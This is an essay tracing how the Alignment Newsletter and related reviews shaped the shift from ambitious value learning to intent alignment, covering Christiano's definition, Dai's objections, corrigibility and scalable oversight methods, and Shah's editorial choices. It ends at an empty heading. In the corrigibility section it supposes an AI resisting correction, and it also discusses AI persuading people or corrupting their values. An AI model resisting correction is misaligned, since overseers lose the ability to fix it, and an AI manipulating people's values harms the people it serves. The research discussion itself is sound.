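# Did the Alignment Newsletter and the Annual Literature Reviews Spread the Idea of Intent Alignment?

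## What is intent alignment, and how does it differ from learning human values?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. In the late 2010s, three publications summarized alignment research for readers who could not follow all of it: the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah sent out from April 2018; Shah's "AI Alignment 2018-19 Review", published in January 2020; and a yearly literature review and charity comparison that the pseudonymous author Larks wrote for donors from 2016 to 2021. During those years, many alignment researchers shifted from teaching machines the whole of human values to building systems that try to do what their users want, and to finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. It is hard to say whether the summaries helped cause this shift or recorded a change that had other causes, partly because Shah argued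 for the shift himself.

Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisers of his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment* introduced him as best known for the newsletter. Much of the argument took place on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and comment on work. Its posts are shared with LessWrong, a larger discussion site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older participant in the argument, was best known for its work on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should think and choose.

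### Ambitious value learning

Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, the announcement of a Cambridge reading group, described the older programme as the "traditional" one in AI safety. Its aim is to learn all of human values, or write them down, and later give them to an AI to maximise. The reasoning is that a very capable AI with long-term goals will push the world hard towards those goals and sacrifice whatever they leave out. To leave nothing out, the AI needs the correct utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome by how good it is. Garriga Alonso noted that ambitious value learning is almost the only solution for anyone who pictures advanced AI in this way.

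Narrow value learning requires much less. The system learns what someone wants in a limited matter, such as how tidy to keep a room or which emails to answer, without trying to work out what that person would want done with the whole future. A mistake about the room is an annoyance, but ambitious value learning has to be good enough for a very powerful system to optimise what it has learned without supervision. The main objection to ambitious value learning concerns this requirement.

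The objection is that behaviour alone does not separate a person's values from their mistakes. Suppose a woman chooses cake over salad at eight lunches out of ten. A common model of noisy choice sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in how strongly the two options attract her. Let *v* be how much more she values the cake, and *t* the extra attraction from a temptation that she would disown on reflection. Then *v* + *t* = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. She may feel no temptation, so that *v* is 1.39 and *t* is 0, or she may value the salad more, so that *v* is −1 and *t* is 2.39. Both accounts predict cake on 80% of days, so observing more lunches would give a better estimate of the sum but not of *v* or *t* separately. Yet an AI that believed the first account would order her cake, while one that believed the second might take the cake away.

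Asking her does not solve this problem, because her answers are behaviour too, and someone has to decide when they are reliable. A brain scan also has to be interpreted. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the general point that the same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person with some set of values, a perfectly irrational person with the opposite values, and a creature with no values at all that just behaves this way. He and Sören Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the right one.

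Shah gathered this material in *Value Learning* (2018–19), a series of posts by several writers on the Alignment Forum. One post is titled "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…". Another concludes that even an "easy" version of the problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, is still hard. In an early comment, Shah told readers that he meant to argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

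People can still infer what others want, and often do, by relying on shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake. The argument shows that these assumptions have to come from outside the data. A colleague whose assumptions are slightly wrong might bring someone the wrong lunch, but a powerful optimiser with the same flaw may do much more harm.

### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a different target in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He published the essay on 7 April 2018 and reposted it that autumn on the Alignment Forum. Shah's newsletter covered the repost in issue 33, on 19 November. Christiano acknowledged that his definition was much narrower than some others. It covers getting an AI to *try* to do the right thing, but not finding out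 what the right thing is.

Christiano's model was a human assistant doing their best. Suppose the assistant believes that H likes apples and buys some, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to get H what H wanted. Philosophers would say that Christiano meant the definition *de dicto*, so the assistant's aim is to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to aim at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and so would not count as aligned.

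An AI that is aligned in this sense can still make serious errors. It may misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or make moral or psychological errors. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not more aligned. It also has to decide what to do when it is unsure. Whether it should stop and ask about the fruit depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

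Human wants still matter for intent alignment. Christiano called the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. He used "want" to mean something closer to what H would want after thinking it over than to what H asks for. Intent alignment therefore differs from value learning mostly in when the system needs to understand human values. An ambitious value learner needs an account of them good enough to optimise before it can safely act on a large scale, while an intent-aligned system can begin with a poor account and improve it as it works, provided that it is trying to.

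### Two ways to divide the problem

In a long comment on the reposted essay, Shah compared two ways of dividing the work. The first, which Shah called the definition-optimisation decomposition, is to define the behaviour one wants from an AI and then figure out how to obtain it. Shah placed ambitious value learning in the definition half. The second, the motivation-competence decomposition, is to build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah understood Christiano to be proposing this second approach.

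Shah's first reason for liking this division was that it puts the major, urgent difficulty into a single subproblem. A well-meaning but clumsy system will make mistakes, but they seem much less likely to cause human extinction. Under the other division, a failure in either half could be fatal. Shah also thought that safety would degrade more gradually. Goodhart's law, that a measure goes bad once people optimise for it, suggests that a slightly wrong definition can lead to a very bad result, whereas a slightly wrong motivation might not matter so much. There is also an existence proof of a sort, since it is easy to imagine a person who is sincerely trying to help, but no human knows how to derive the optimal behaviour for someone else's goals. Finally, researchers had worked for quite some time with the definition-optimisation picture, modelling AI systems as maximisers of expected utility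 (the average score of possible outcomes, weighted by probability), and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah also listed drawbacks. The new division was informal, while the old one could draw on existing mathematics. Hardly anyone had worked within the new division, so progress might not be possible. And many researchers would reply that any sufficiently intelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser anyway, which would bring back all the old problems. Shah argued against that reply in the second chapter of the *Value Learning* series.

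Part of the optimism about gentle failure rested on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to keep people informed, in control and able to correct it or shut it down. Christiano hoped that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible system would help people find its remaining faults, so that successive versions would become more corrigible. For example, an AI that wrongly buys apples would report what it had done, listen to the correction and soon buy oranges instead. But good intentions don't guarantee corrigibility. Dai pointed out that an AI serving a person's considered preferences might correctly learn that the person *currently* wants it to accept correction, and still resist because it had wrongly concluded that the person would want something else on reflection.

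Another weak point is that the line between a mistake and a bad motive is unclear. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, raised this problem in a later review of Christiano's essay. Her example was a system that infers a person's goals from behaviour, uses a bad model of human error, and arrives at entirely the wrong goals. Whether the system is trying to do what the person wants but is misinformed, or is pursuing something unrelated, seems to depend on how an observer interprets the algorithm. Shah replied that the system as described was not intent aligned, though he could see the fuzziness, and that it was even clearer that the system was not corrigible. He thought most cases would be clear once one knew all the facts.

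Kosoy also doubted that good intentions were enough to deal with the urgent core of the problem. Shah answered with a toy case in which someone will flip a fair coin 21 times and you must say whether heads outnumbered tails. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Using machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying to build machine B, and guessing if you don't finish, gives the right answer 75% of the time. Shah meant this only to show why one might prefer an imperfect method that people can build. The example doesn't settle whether intent alignment resembles machine A, which is the point in dispute.

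### Dai's objections, and the replies

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, thought Shah's comment was a very good explanation and agreed with most of it. But Dai objected that dividing the problem into "motivation" and "competence" put some problems Dai considered crucial in the "competence" half and implied that they could wait. These included helping people better understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs.

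Dai was worried about what he called the corruption of human values. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and human moral judgement may well have the same weakness. An AI that was sincerely trying to help could give people so much power, so fast, that their moral development did not keep up. It could also supply them with irresistible new entertainments, or respond to requests for philosophical advice with arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano's definition does not rule out these outcomes, because the AI is trying to help in each case.

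Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values, and to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai answered that it was easy to realise this but much harder to actually help, and asked how the AI could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. Shah suggested gradually widening the range of things the AI does, with a lot of caution and human deliberation before anything drastic. Beyond that, he relied more on people than on AI design. If the people running the systems were persuaded that these questions are hard, he thought, a helpful AI would help with them. Dai thought this kind of coordination would most likely fail. He also asked, fairly, why the same faith in coordination did not make work on motivation less urgent too. Shah answered that the public is especially wary of new things, and that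 rules are easier to make before a practice takes hold than after. He did not put much weight on these reasons, which he called an attempt to explain an intuition.

Christiano agreed that it was bad to use a definition to push research up or down the list of priorities. At first he regretted having written that the broader sense included many "much less urgent" subproblems, but he later decided that the sentence did say what he meant. He explained that the narrow definition covers just one of the important problems, while the broad definition covers a mix of important and unimportant ones. As a rough estimate, he put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within twenty years (as people experience them) above one in three. He guessed that alignment failures in those scenarios would destroy about a fifth of the future's value. Together, these figures give an expected loss of about 0.3% a year.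 He thought work on how values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective.

Dai thought the risks from AI motivation and from the corruption of values were comparable, but this made little difference to what Dai or Christiano recommended. By Dai's count, about twenty people worked full time on AI motivation and nobody worked on the corruption of values. Dai argued that even if the second risk were ten times smaller, at least two people should work on it. Christiano said that a ratio of ten to one felt about right. Dai still worried that phrases like "the urgent part" would put people off the neglected problem before they had looked into it for themselves. Shah supported using the decomposition without the claim about urgency, but suspected that the two were already quite hard to separate.

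Dai also objected to Christiano's use of the word "alignment". MIRI had used "AI alignment" before Christiano's essay, and Arbital, an explanatory website that people from MIRI wrote for, defined it as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. A reader who learned the word there could mistake optimism about Christiano's problem for optimism about the much larger one. Dai added that even when the meaning was clear, using the word in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

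Christiano replied that he had adopted the word in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who disliked his earlier term, "control". An early MIRI document had called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which Christiano considered practically equivalent to his own definition as a research goal. He thought the Arbital sense was too broad to be useful, because better predictions also lead to better outcomes, so nearly everyone who improves AI could claim to be working on alignment. He proposed "beneficial AI" for the larger topic. Dai would have accepted that if everyone could agree to switch, but they did not. Both had a case on the history, since the broad definition was in print and much of what MIRI people wrote about alignment was about pointing an AI in the right direction. Dai seems to have been right about the practical risk of confusion, because a second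 label was later needed.

### How the label came in

The idea of intent alignment is older than the name. In November 2016, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) still used "control" for the problem of getting AI systems to attempt the right thing, and "value alignment" for making systems that share human preferences. Two years later, in the exchange with Dai, the candidate names for the narrow sense were "AI motivation", which Christiano rejected as too anthropomorphic, and "de dicto value alignment". "Intent alignment" was in use by March 2019, when *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described what might happen if people failed to solve it, though the phrase may be somewhat older. Replying to Dai under that post, Christiano set aside several other dangers as "different problems not related to intent alignment per se". By December 2021, when Filan (2021)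 interviewed him for a podcast, he was giving his old definition under the new name. Searching the digests for the phrase will therefore miss about a year in which the idea was already circulating simply as "alignment".

Someone on MIRI's side later gave an account of why the narrow sense of "alignment" spread. MIRI had wanted a neutral word for the full technical problem, but Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, and later Christiano had a different meaning in mind, and the two camps never agreed on one. In this account, intent alignment took off because Russell and Christiano advocated the usage and encouraged others to adopt it. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a word more than a research programme, but it explains the turn without reference to Shah's newsletter or Larks's reviews.

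### Methods that suit the intent framing

A system can learn to do what people want only if people can tell whether it has done so, and on hard tasks they often can't. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on work too hard for them to judge unaided. Three such proposals were prominent in 2018, and none requires anyone to write down human values first.

Iterated amplification is Christiano's own proposal. It starts with a model that imitates a person answering questions. In the amplification step, the person answers harder questions by breaking each one into parts and giving the parts to several copies of the model. In the distillation step, researchers train a new model to reproduce, faster and alone, what the person and the copies achieved together. For this step, they usually had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as well as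 imitation. They then repeat both steps with the new model. If the person hands out ten sub-questions each time, then after three rounds the model stands in for a tree of about a thousand small consultations. Human judgement supplies the standard at every step, and the hope is that the system stays helpful as it becomes more capable than the person it started from.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. The judge doesn't have to follow every step of a thousand-step argument, because the opponent is rewarded for pointing out the one that fails. In an analogy from complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished proof in reasonable time can handle problems in the class NP, but by listening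 to two perfect debaters the same judge can in principle handle PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger. Real judges have biases, and real debaters may be better at rhetoric than at truth, so the analogy is more a reason to run experiments than a guarantee that debate will work.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling later that year. In ordinary reward modelling, people rate a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system is trained to score well by that model. In the recursive version, systems trained this way help people rate the next, harder task. A person who could not assess a long AI-written novel alone might do so with one assistant that summarises the plot, another that checks it for contradictions and a third that comments on the prose. Leike and colleagues argued that the assistants' jobs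 would be easier for people to supervise because they are narrower than the novelist's.

All three are ways to produce a better training signal, but a good signal does not determine what the trained system is trying to do. Christiano had illustrated this in the essay with evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness, though it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it. A model that earns high marks from a well-assisted judge may have learned to help, or it may have learned something else that earns high marks for now.

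## How did the newsletter choose, sort and judge research?

The Alignment Newsletter began with a suggestion at a CHAI seminar that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to the others. Shah already had a system for this, so he volunteered to do it every time. He also summarised papers for his own notes, so he added quick summaries and advice about who should read what. He ran the list inside CHAI for a little under two months, and on 9 April 2018 he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient.

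Shah aimed to list the week's relevant reading for technical safety researchers and help them decide what to read. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had begun contributing the previous autumn. He could usually tell in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter. Most of the time went on reading and summarising. He put in 700 to 800 hours in the first year, and reckoned that he would not otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of them.

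That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced a larger operation, with eight active summarisers, optional pay, a formal application process and Georg Arndt replacing Shah as publisher. New contributors helped Shah return to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues. By 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half of them had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was writing most of the content. The index page, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists 173 issues. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, whose episode for issue 173 came out on 21 July 2022.

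### One paper's route

Recursive reward modelling, the proposal from Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, appeared in issue 34 in late November 2018. Shah looked for new work in other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for finding preprints. By the following spring he was complaining that Twitter seemed to have learned to show him attention-grabbing material instead of academic work, and that Arxiv Sanity, once his main source for papers, had more or less stopped working for him.

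Each item Shah chose became a row in a public spreadsheet, and a script turned new rows into the email. He told readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet and incidentally sent out a list of changes every week. He searched the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of a paper.

Shah put the DeepMind paper in the category "Learning human intent" and made it the issue's only highlight. He explained how trained helpers let a person judge something like a fantasy novel, and listed the main open problems. In his opinion, the proposal was a kind of narrow value learning, because it learns a reward for a particular task rather than a "true human utility function". He also compared it with iterated amplification and debate, which he pictured as working on a tree of arguments. Amplification learns to break arguments down and put them back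 together, while in debate a person judges a single path through the tree. Recursive reward modelling seemed less recursive to him, because the helpers usually do a different kind of task from the one a person wants to evaluate.

Shah also had a practical doubt. Someone training a system to teach children mathematics would have to wait days or months for each result before evaluating it. He said such considerations made him a bit less optimistic about the method, and that he looked forward to work that proved him wrong. The issue went out by email, with copies on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter.

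### The rules, and what they do to the picture

Shah explained his editorial policy in issue 149, in 2021, after a couple of readers asked him to clarify it. He described what he did without promising to continue, and said the policy had gradually changed since the newsletter began.

Shah only summarised an article if it contained something conceptually new to the newsletter and enough evidence to convince him that the new thing was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for some way it might help an alignment researcher. Requiring novelty favoured papers that introduced an idea over later papers that checked it. Shah said he usually wouldn't cover a replication, though he could imagine doing so if he had doubted the original result. Regular readers were therefore more likely to learn that someone had proposed a method than that later work had confirmed it.

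Shah wrote summaries that a paper's authors would agree with, but he usually left out claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. He typically explained his disagreement with a central claim in the opinion, though not always, since he might have made the point before or might need too much space to make it. Under this rule, the summary of a paper with one solid result and two doubtful asides would include only the result. Shah often let authors comment on a draft, and most were happy apart from a few specific nitpicks. In late 2021, his summary of a debate between Ngo and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky started a discussion with Yudkowsky, and Shah revised the summary before publishing it in the newsletter.

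Shah gave his own views in the opinions, which he thought were probably the newsletter's key feature. Researchers write about ideas they consider important, so even honest papers tend to be positive. Shah thought that a researcher who hadn't done the work could help readers judge how much it mattered. But each item normally had only one opinion. Ngo and Hendrycks signed opinions on some of the papers they summarised, mostly in machine learning. Readers usually got only Shah's view on alignment proposals.

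To choose highlights, he asked whether an article seemed useful for most technical alignment researchers to read, which is different from asking whether the work is good or important. His example was a paper of practical tips for getting systems to learn from human feedback. Even if it were excellent and did a lot of good, he probably wouldn't highlight it, because many alignment researchers don't build such systems. The test favours ideas that are useful across specialities, such as a new way of dividing up the alignment problem, and may exclude careful engineering results.

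Shah also decided at the outset to avoid strongly criticizing any particular piece of research. He kept his stronger disagreements for the Alignment Forum, emails, conversations and CHAI's internal version of the newsletter. He acknowledged that this had drawbacks, but did not think intellectual progress needed to happen in the newsletter. One reader found the policy sensible but said that the lack of strong negative opinions made them feel less urgency about correcting anything.

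Under these rules, Shah chose articles he thought were good, left out many of the parts he thought were wrong, and commented gently on the rest. So someone who read only the public version could not tell whether a lukewarm opinion meant mild doubt or a strong objection that Shah had raised elsewhere. He criticized whole approaches more openly. For instance, he said he was less confident than MIRI seemed to be that anyone could write down a clean theory of intelligence.

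### Headings and counts

Shah's categories changed quite a lot in 2018. In April, the headings under "Technical AI alignment" in issue 2 were "Problems", "Iterated distillation and amplification", "Agent foundations", "Reward learning theory", "Handling groups of agents", and "Interpretability". A week later, *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (Shah, 2018) added "Technical agendas and prioritization" and shortened "Reward learning theory" to "Reward learning". Both issues had separate sections for near-term concerns, strategy and policy, AI capabilities, and news.

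By 5 November Shah had begun using the heading "Learning human intent". Later that month he was also using "Verification", "Robustness", "Forecasting" and "Field building". He had moved adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, out of "Near-term concerns" and into technical alignment, and had renamed "AI capabilities" to "Other progress in AI".

In *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018), Shah used the heading "Learning human intent" for four papers on subjects such as imitating demonstrations and inferring rewards in video games. This is ordinary reward and imitation learning, and much of it is the kind of work he would have put under "Reward learning" in April, so the heading isn't evidence of the turn towards intent alignment. Iterated amplification, the method most closely tied to Christiano's definition, had its own heading from the second issue onwards.

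The table counts entries under "Technical AI alignment" in seven issues from 2018. Bare links count as entries, and two posts that share an entry count as one. The agent foundations column includes posts on fixed-point theorems and essays on embedded agency, MIRI's term for the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The seven issues include the ones that covered Christiano's essay, the first value learning essays and Dai's posts on human safety, so they are not a random sample.

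| Issue | Learning values, rewards or intent | Iterated amplification | Agent foundations | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (April) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 (April) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 31 (November) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 (November) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| 33 (November) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 34 (November) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 37 (December) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| All seven | 18 | 13 | 16 | 33 | 80 |

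Across the four November issues, entries on learning values fell from eight to one while entries on amplification rose from none to four. Most of this change came from the Alignment Forum's posting schedule rather than the wider turn in the newsletter. The Forum launched that autumn with a daily post from one of three series, on embedded agency, iterated amplification and value learning. A short series of mathematical exercises followed. These four series supplied 25 of the 56 entries in the November issues, so Shah's weekly mix depended heavily on what the Forum had published that week.

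The newsletter covered some of the sixteen entries in the agent foundations column in much more depth than others. Six appeared under the plain heading "Agent foundations", and all six were links with no summary or opinion. In the retrospective, Shah said that he often left out good work in this area because it was hard for him to understand. But he summarised the introductory essays on embedded agency at length and gave opinions on most of them, though he warned that two of the opinions were ramblings about topics he hadn't thought about much. When the fixed-point exercises began, he wrote that he had no opinion worth giving and would not cover them.

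A newsletter reader in 2018 could learn why MIRI thought its problems mattered, but would see its technical results mostly as a list of titles. The editor could tell readers which papers on reward learning and amplification were worth the effort. This difference came from how much one doctoral student could follow in a week, not from any rule.

### Christiano's essay, twice

Shah covered *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* twice in 2018. In issue 2, in April, he filed it under "Problems" and gave it a few sentences. He thought it was short and readable, and that anyone who agreed with the summary might not get much out of it. It wasn't among that week's highlights, which were OpenAI's charter, one researcher's lessons from reproducing a machine-learning paper, and an introduction to voting theory.

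After Christiano reposted the essay, Shah returned to it in issue 33, on 19 November, and filed it under the iterated amplification series. Two weeks earlier, when the Forum launched, Shah had written that he would probably end up highlighting every post in the three series. He instead gave each series its own category and asked readers to treat everything in those categories as a highlight. The essay therefore counted as a highlight because it belonged to one of the series, not because Shah had singled it out, and the same was true of the essays on embedded agency.

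The November summary is 100 words long and mostly faithful. Shah reported that on Christiano's definition an aligned AI can still make mistakes through incompetence, and that the definition is informal. But Christiano had defined alignment with an operator, H, while Shah wrote of an AI that is trying to do what "humans" want. The change matters because an assistant serving one person and an assistant serving humanity raise different problems, and a reader of the summary could easily miss which one Christiano meant. Shah also made Christiano sound slightly surer than he was. Christiano expected his rough idea to match some more precise concept, but added that this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress. The summary says only that he expects a precise notion to emerge. It also leaves out his example of apples and oranges and the *de dicto* reading that the example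 illustrates.

The opinion, at about 225 words, is more than twice as long as the summary and contains most of the argument. In it, Shah contrasted Christiano's approach with ambitious value learning. Christiano's essay does not mention ambitious value learning, so any reader of issue 33 who came to see intent alignment as an alternative to learning human values got that contrast from Shah. Shah also introduced the split between motivation and competence as his own interpretation of the post, listed six points in its favour, and strongly encouraged readers to look at his long comment on the Forum. He gave the drawbacks one sentence, saying that the split was informal and imprecise and might be impossible to work on.

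Shah also attributed the claim about urgency to Christiano at first, then made it himself. In his April summary, Shah wrote that Christiano considered preventing catastrophic mistakes less urgent than alignment. Christiano is vaguer in the essay, saying only that broader definitions include many subproblems he thinks are much less urgent. In November, Shah left urgency out of the summary, but the first advantage in his own list was that the new division isolated the urgent part of the problem.

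Dai objected to this claim, but issue 33 does not include his objection. The discussion under the reposted essay was only a few days old, and Dai may have written some or all of his replies after the email went out. Readers who took Shah's advice and opened his comment would eventually have found Dai's reply near it. The email itself gave six reasons for the new division and did not mention any disagreement about where the division placed the urgent problems.

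### The value learning essays

Shah was also editing the *Value Learning* series, which made it awkward for him to cover it in the newsletter. Issues 31 and 32 contain seven entries from the series. He had written three, including the preface, and collected the others from Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. He summarised five in full and gave a sixth, on future directions, a single sentence. He told readers that the preface was only for people who meant to read the full posts, and he gave no opinion on any of the seven.

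The summaries are good, and far more detailed than a reading list needs. For Armstrong's essay, Shah gave the formal version of the argument that the same behaviour fits opposite values. In this version, a person has a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes, and a planning method *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour, so the behaviour π equals *p*(*R*). Someone who observes only π has to work out both *p* and *R*. A contrary planner, −*p*, flips the sign of any reward it is given, so with the opposite reward −*R* it produces the same behaviour. A planner that always outputs π fits just as well with a reward of zero everywhere. All of these pairs match the person perfectly, but an AI that kept only the reward and maximised it would act very differently in each case.

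To explain an essay by Evans and Steinhardt, Shah used the example of a student who studies all the time. A learner that looks at short stretches of behaviour might infer that the student enjoys studying, when the student actually wants a good grade. The mistaken model could still predict the student's behaviour correctly about 99% of the time, because the student does study most days. Small gains in predictive accuracy can therefore conceal large errors about what someone wants, and the problem gets worse when people have long-term plans.

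These entries lack a second view. In the retrospective, Shah worried that posts he had written got no fresh perspective, and he saw no obvious easy solution. Ngo was already writing signed opinions on other papers in the same two issues, so it might at least have been worth asking him. Readers got the case against ambitious value learning as plain summary, without the "Rohin's opinion" labels that elsewhere showed they were reading one person's judgement. The problem was still there in issue 149, where Shah summarised a paper he had co-written, said so, and gave no opinion.

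Shah was more explicit about his own position when he covered other people's posts. In *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues, and an approach*, an issue from around December 2018, he discussed an article calling for a theory of human values. He strongly agreed that researchers should not patch together value learning methods to infer a fixed set of preferences and then optimise those preferences over the long term. But he suspected that a theory of values would have the same flaw, because it would fit the present and miss later changes. He preferred to look for equally useful designs that do not pursue a long-term goal of this kind.

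### Dai's objections reach the newsletter

Dai's worries about human values did appear in the newsletter, a month after issue 33. In December 2018 he published *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, and Shah made them a joint highlight in issue 37. The issue came out on 17 December, about 21 hours after Dai's second post, according to the timestamps on GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

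The summary is long and fair. Shah explained Dai's point that "aligned" AI systems could still corrupt human values by accident. He also covered Dai's worry that groups might deliberately use their AIs to pull other people's values towards their own. The attacker has a clear objective, while the defender has to tell manipulation from useful information. Among other things, Dai suggested having AI systems learn from idealised people living in safe and familiar surroundings, and ignore real people's preferences once they began to diverge from those of the idealised people.

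Shah said in his opinion that the problems were real and neglected, but devoted most of it to disagreeing about solutions. He doubted that AI systems could do better at philosophy on their first attempt, without human feedback, than people had in thousands of years. In many circumstances he would trust real people with something at stake over idealised people reasoning from a distance. He hoped to train the people who supervise an AI not to have these weaknesses. He saw deliberate corruption as one example of the harm that competing AI systems could do, and wasn't sure why anyone would single it out.

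Dai replied under the issue that he had already answered that last question on the Forum. Shah said he hadn't got to the answer before the issue went out. When Dai asked how newsletter readers would find out, Shah said he could add a note after the highlights in a later issue, and he returned to the point the following week. This is a decent way to handle corrections, but it depended on an author reading the issue closely and speaking up. By Shah's count, he got a comment on the newsletter's content perhaps once every three or four weeks, not counting one colleague at CHAI.

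Issue 37 included Dai's point that an AI trying to help could damage human values, but did not connect it to Christiano's definition of alignment, which Shah had recommended four weeks earlier. It also left out Dai's complaint that using "alignment" in the narrow sense quietly accepts Christiano's priorities, and so might help keep such problems neglected.

The narrow sense of "alignment" kept appearing in the newsletter. In 2019, Shah highlighted Christiano's "AI alignment landscape" in issue 74 and gave the issue a title about separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment and coping with impacts. Alignment is one branch of a larger problem here, which is how Christiano had wanted people to use the word. Shah began putting subjects in his titles with issue 54, and only one of the 120 titles from then on contains the full phrase "intent alignment", that of issue 81, from around the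 turn of 2020. Twelve mention rewards, preferences or what is valuable, so learning what people want remained a regular subject.

### More selection, less overview

At first, Shah considered a fairly small set of subfields relevant, especially reward learning, and he tried to cover most of the good work in them. Over time he became interested in many more subfields and the amount of research grew, so he couldn't keep up. By 2021 he was relying on quick, intuitive guesses about how exciting a paper would turn out to be, and many good and relevant papers never got a summary. He still tried to include nearly every good new piece that dealt directly with alignment.

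Over time, the newsletter covered fewer items per issue and explained them more fully. Issues 2 and 3 each had 21 entries in total, and twelve of those in issue 2 were only links or pointers to another newsletter. Issue 149 had six articles, and Shah summarised them all. He had moved from what he called advertisements, which give a problem and a result so that people can decide whether to read the paper, to explanations, which teach the main idea so that they don't have to read it. Some topics got a whole issue. This was probably an improvement for busy readers, but it also made Shah's choice of papers and his way of explaining them matter more.

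In his three-year retrospective in 2021, Shah said he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would probably pick quite a different set. He described the newsletter as now being about his views, and said it was still a pretty good source for an overview of the field, but less good than before. He had joined DeepMind by then, and told readers that the views were his and not his employer's.

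He dated the change to some time after the newsletter's first anniversary. Before then he was new to the field, and his views seemed to change wildly every couple of months. In 2021 he still felt pretty good about what he had said in a conversation in August 2019, but he doubted that in August 2019 he would have endorsed what he might have said a year earlier.

When Shah recommended Christiano's definition in the autumn of 2018, he had not yet settled into the framework that later guided his choice of papers. In seven months he had gone from finding the essay short and readable to arguing for it at length. At that stage, he looks more like one of the researchers changing their minds than an editor promoting a fixed view. His opinions could still have influenced other people, but the filter he described in 2021 can't explain much of what he covered in 2018.

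He also warned readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, even if they deferred to him completely. He wrote that he was often wrong about how much a piece of work mattered, even by his own understanding of alignment. When he felt lukewarm about a paper and then talked to its authors, his opinion of it almost always improved.

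## How did the 2018-19 review arrange the field?

The newsletter covered whatever researchers had published that week, but Shah had to choose an order for a review of two years. He began with the difficulty of learning human values, then turned to intent alignment, and then to scalable oversight.

Ben Pace, of the team behind the Alignment Forum, suggested the review. Shah posted *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* there in January 2020. He chose from about 500 articles, mostly from 2019, and linked to more than 300. The review opens with a preamble and a 1,600-word short version, followed by a long version of just over 8,000 words. Most of the articles had already appeared in the newsletter, so they went through a similar selection process twice. Shah again preferred conceptual ideas. He left out most papers that mainly improved a measurement, because he could say little about them in a yearly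 review beyond reporting the improvement.

He also left out the names of authors and organisations, and invited readers to judge the arguments by their ideas instead of by trust in whoever wrote them. This is a good reason, but the omission could mislead readers. Much of the material on corrigibility, amplification and what Shah called universality came from Christiano, and readers who didn't follow the links could easily mistake his programme for the converging work of many researchers. They also wouldn't learn that Shah had written one of the main challenges to the traditional case for AI risk. The exception in the technical sections is MIRI, which Shah named when he compared its idea of corrigibility with the one he was using.

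Shah described the literature as a graph, with articles as points and lines joining closely related ones. He picked a route through it that showed the connections most salient to him, and warned that the order did not reflect what he thought most important. But such a route can work as an argument, because each topic supplies the reason for the next.

### The route to intent alignment

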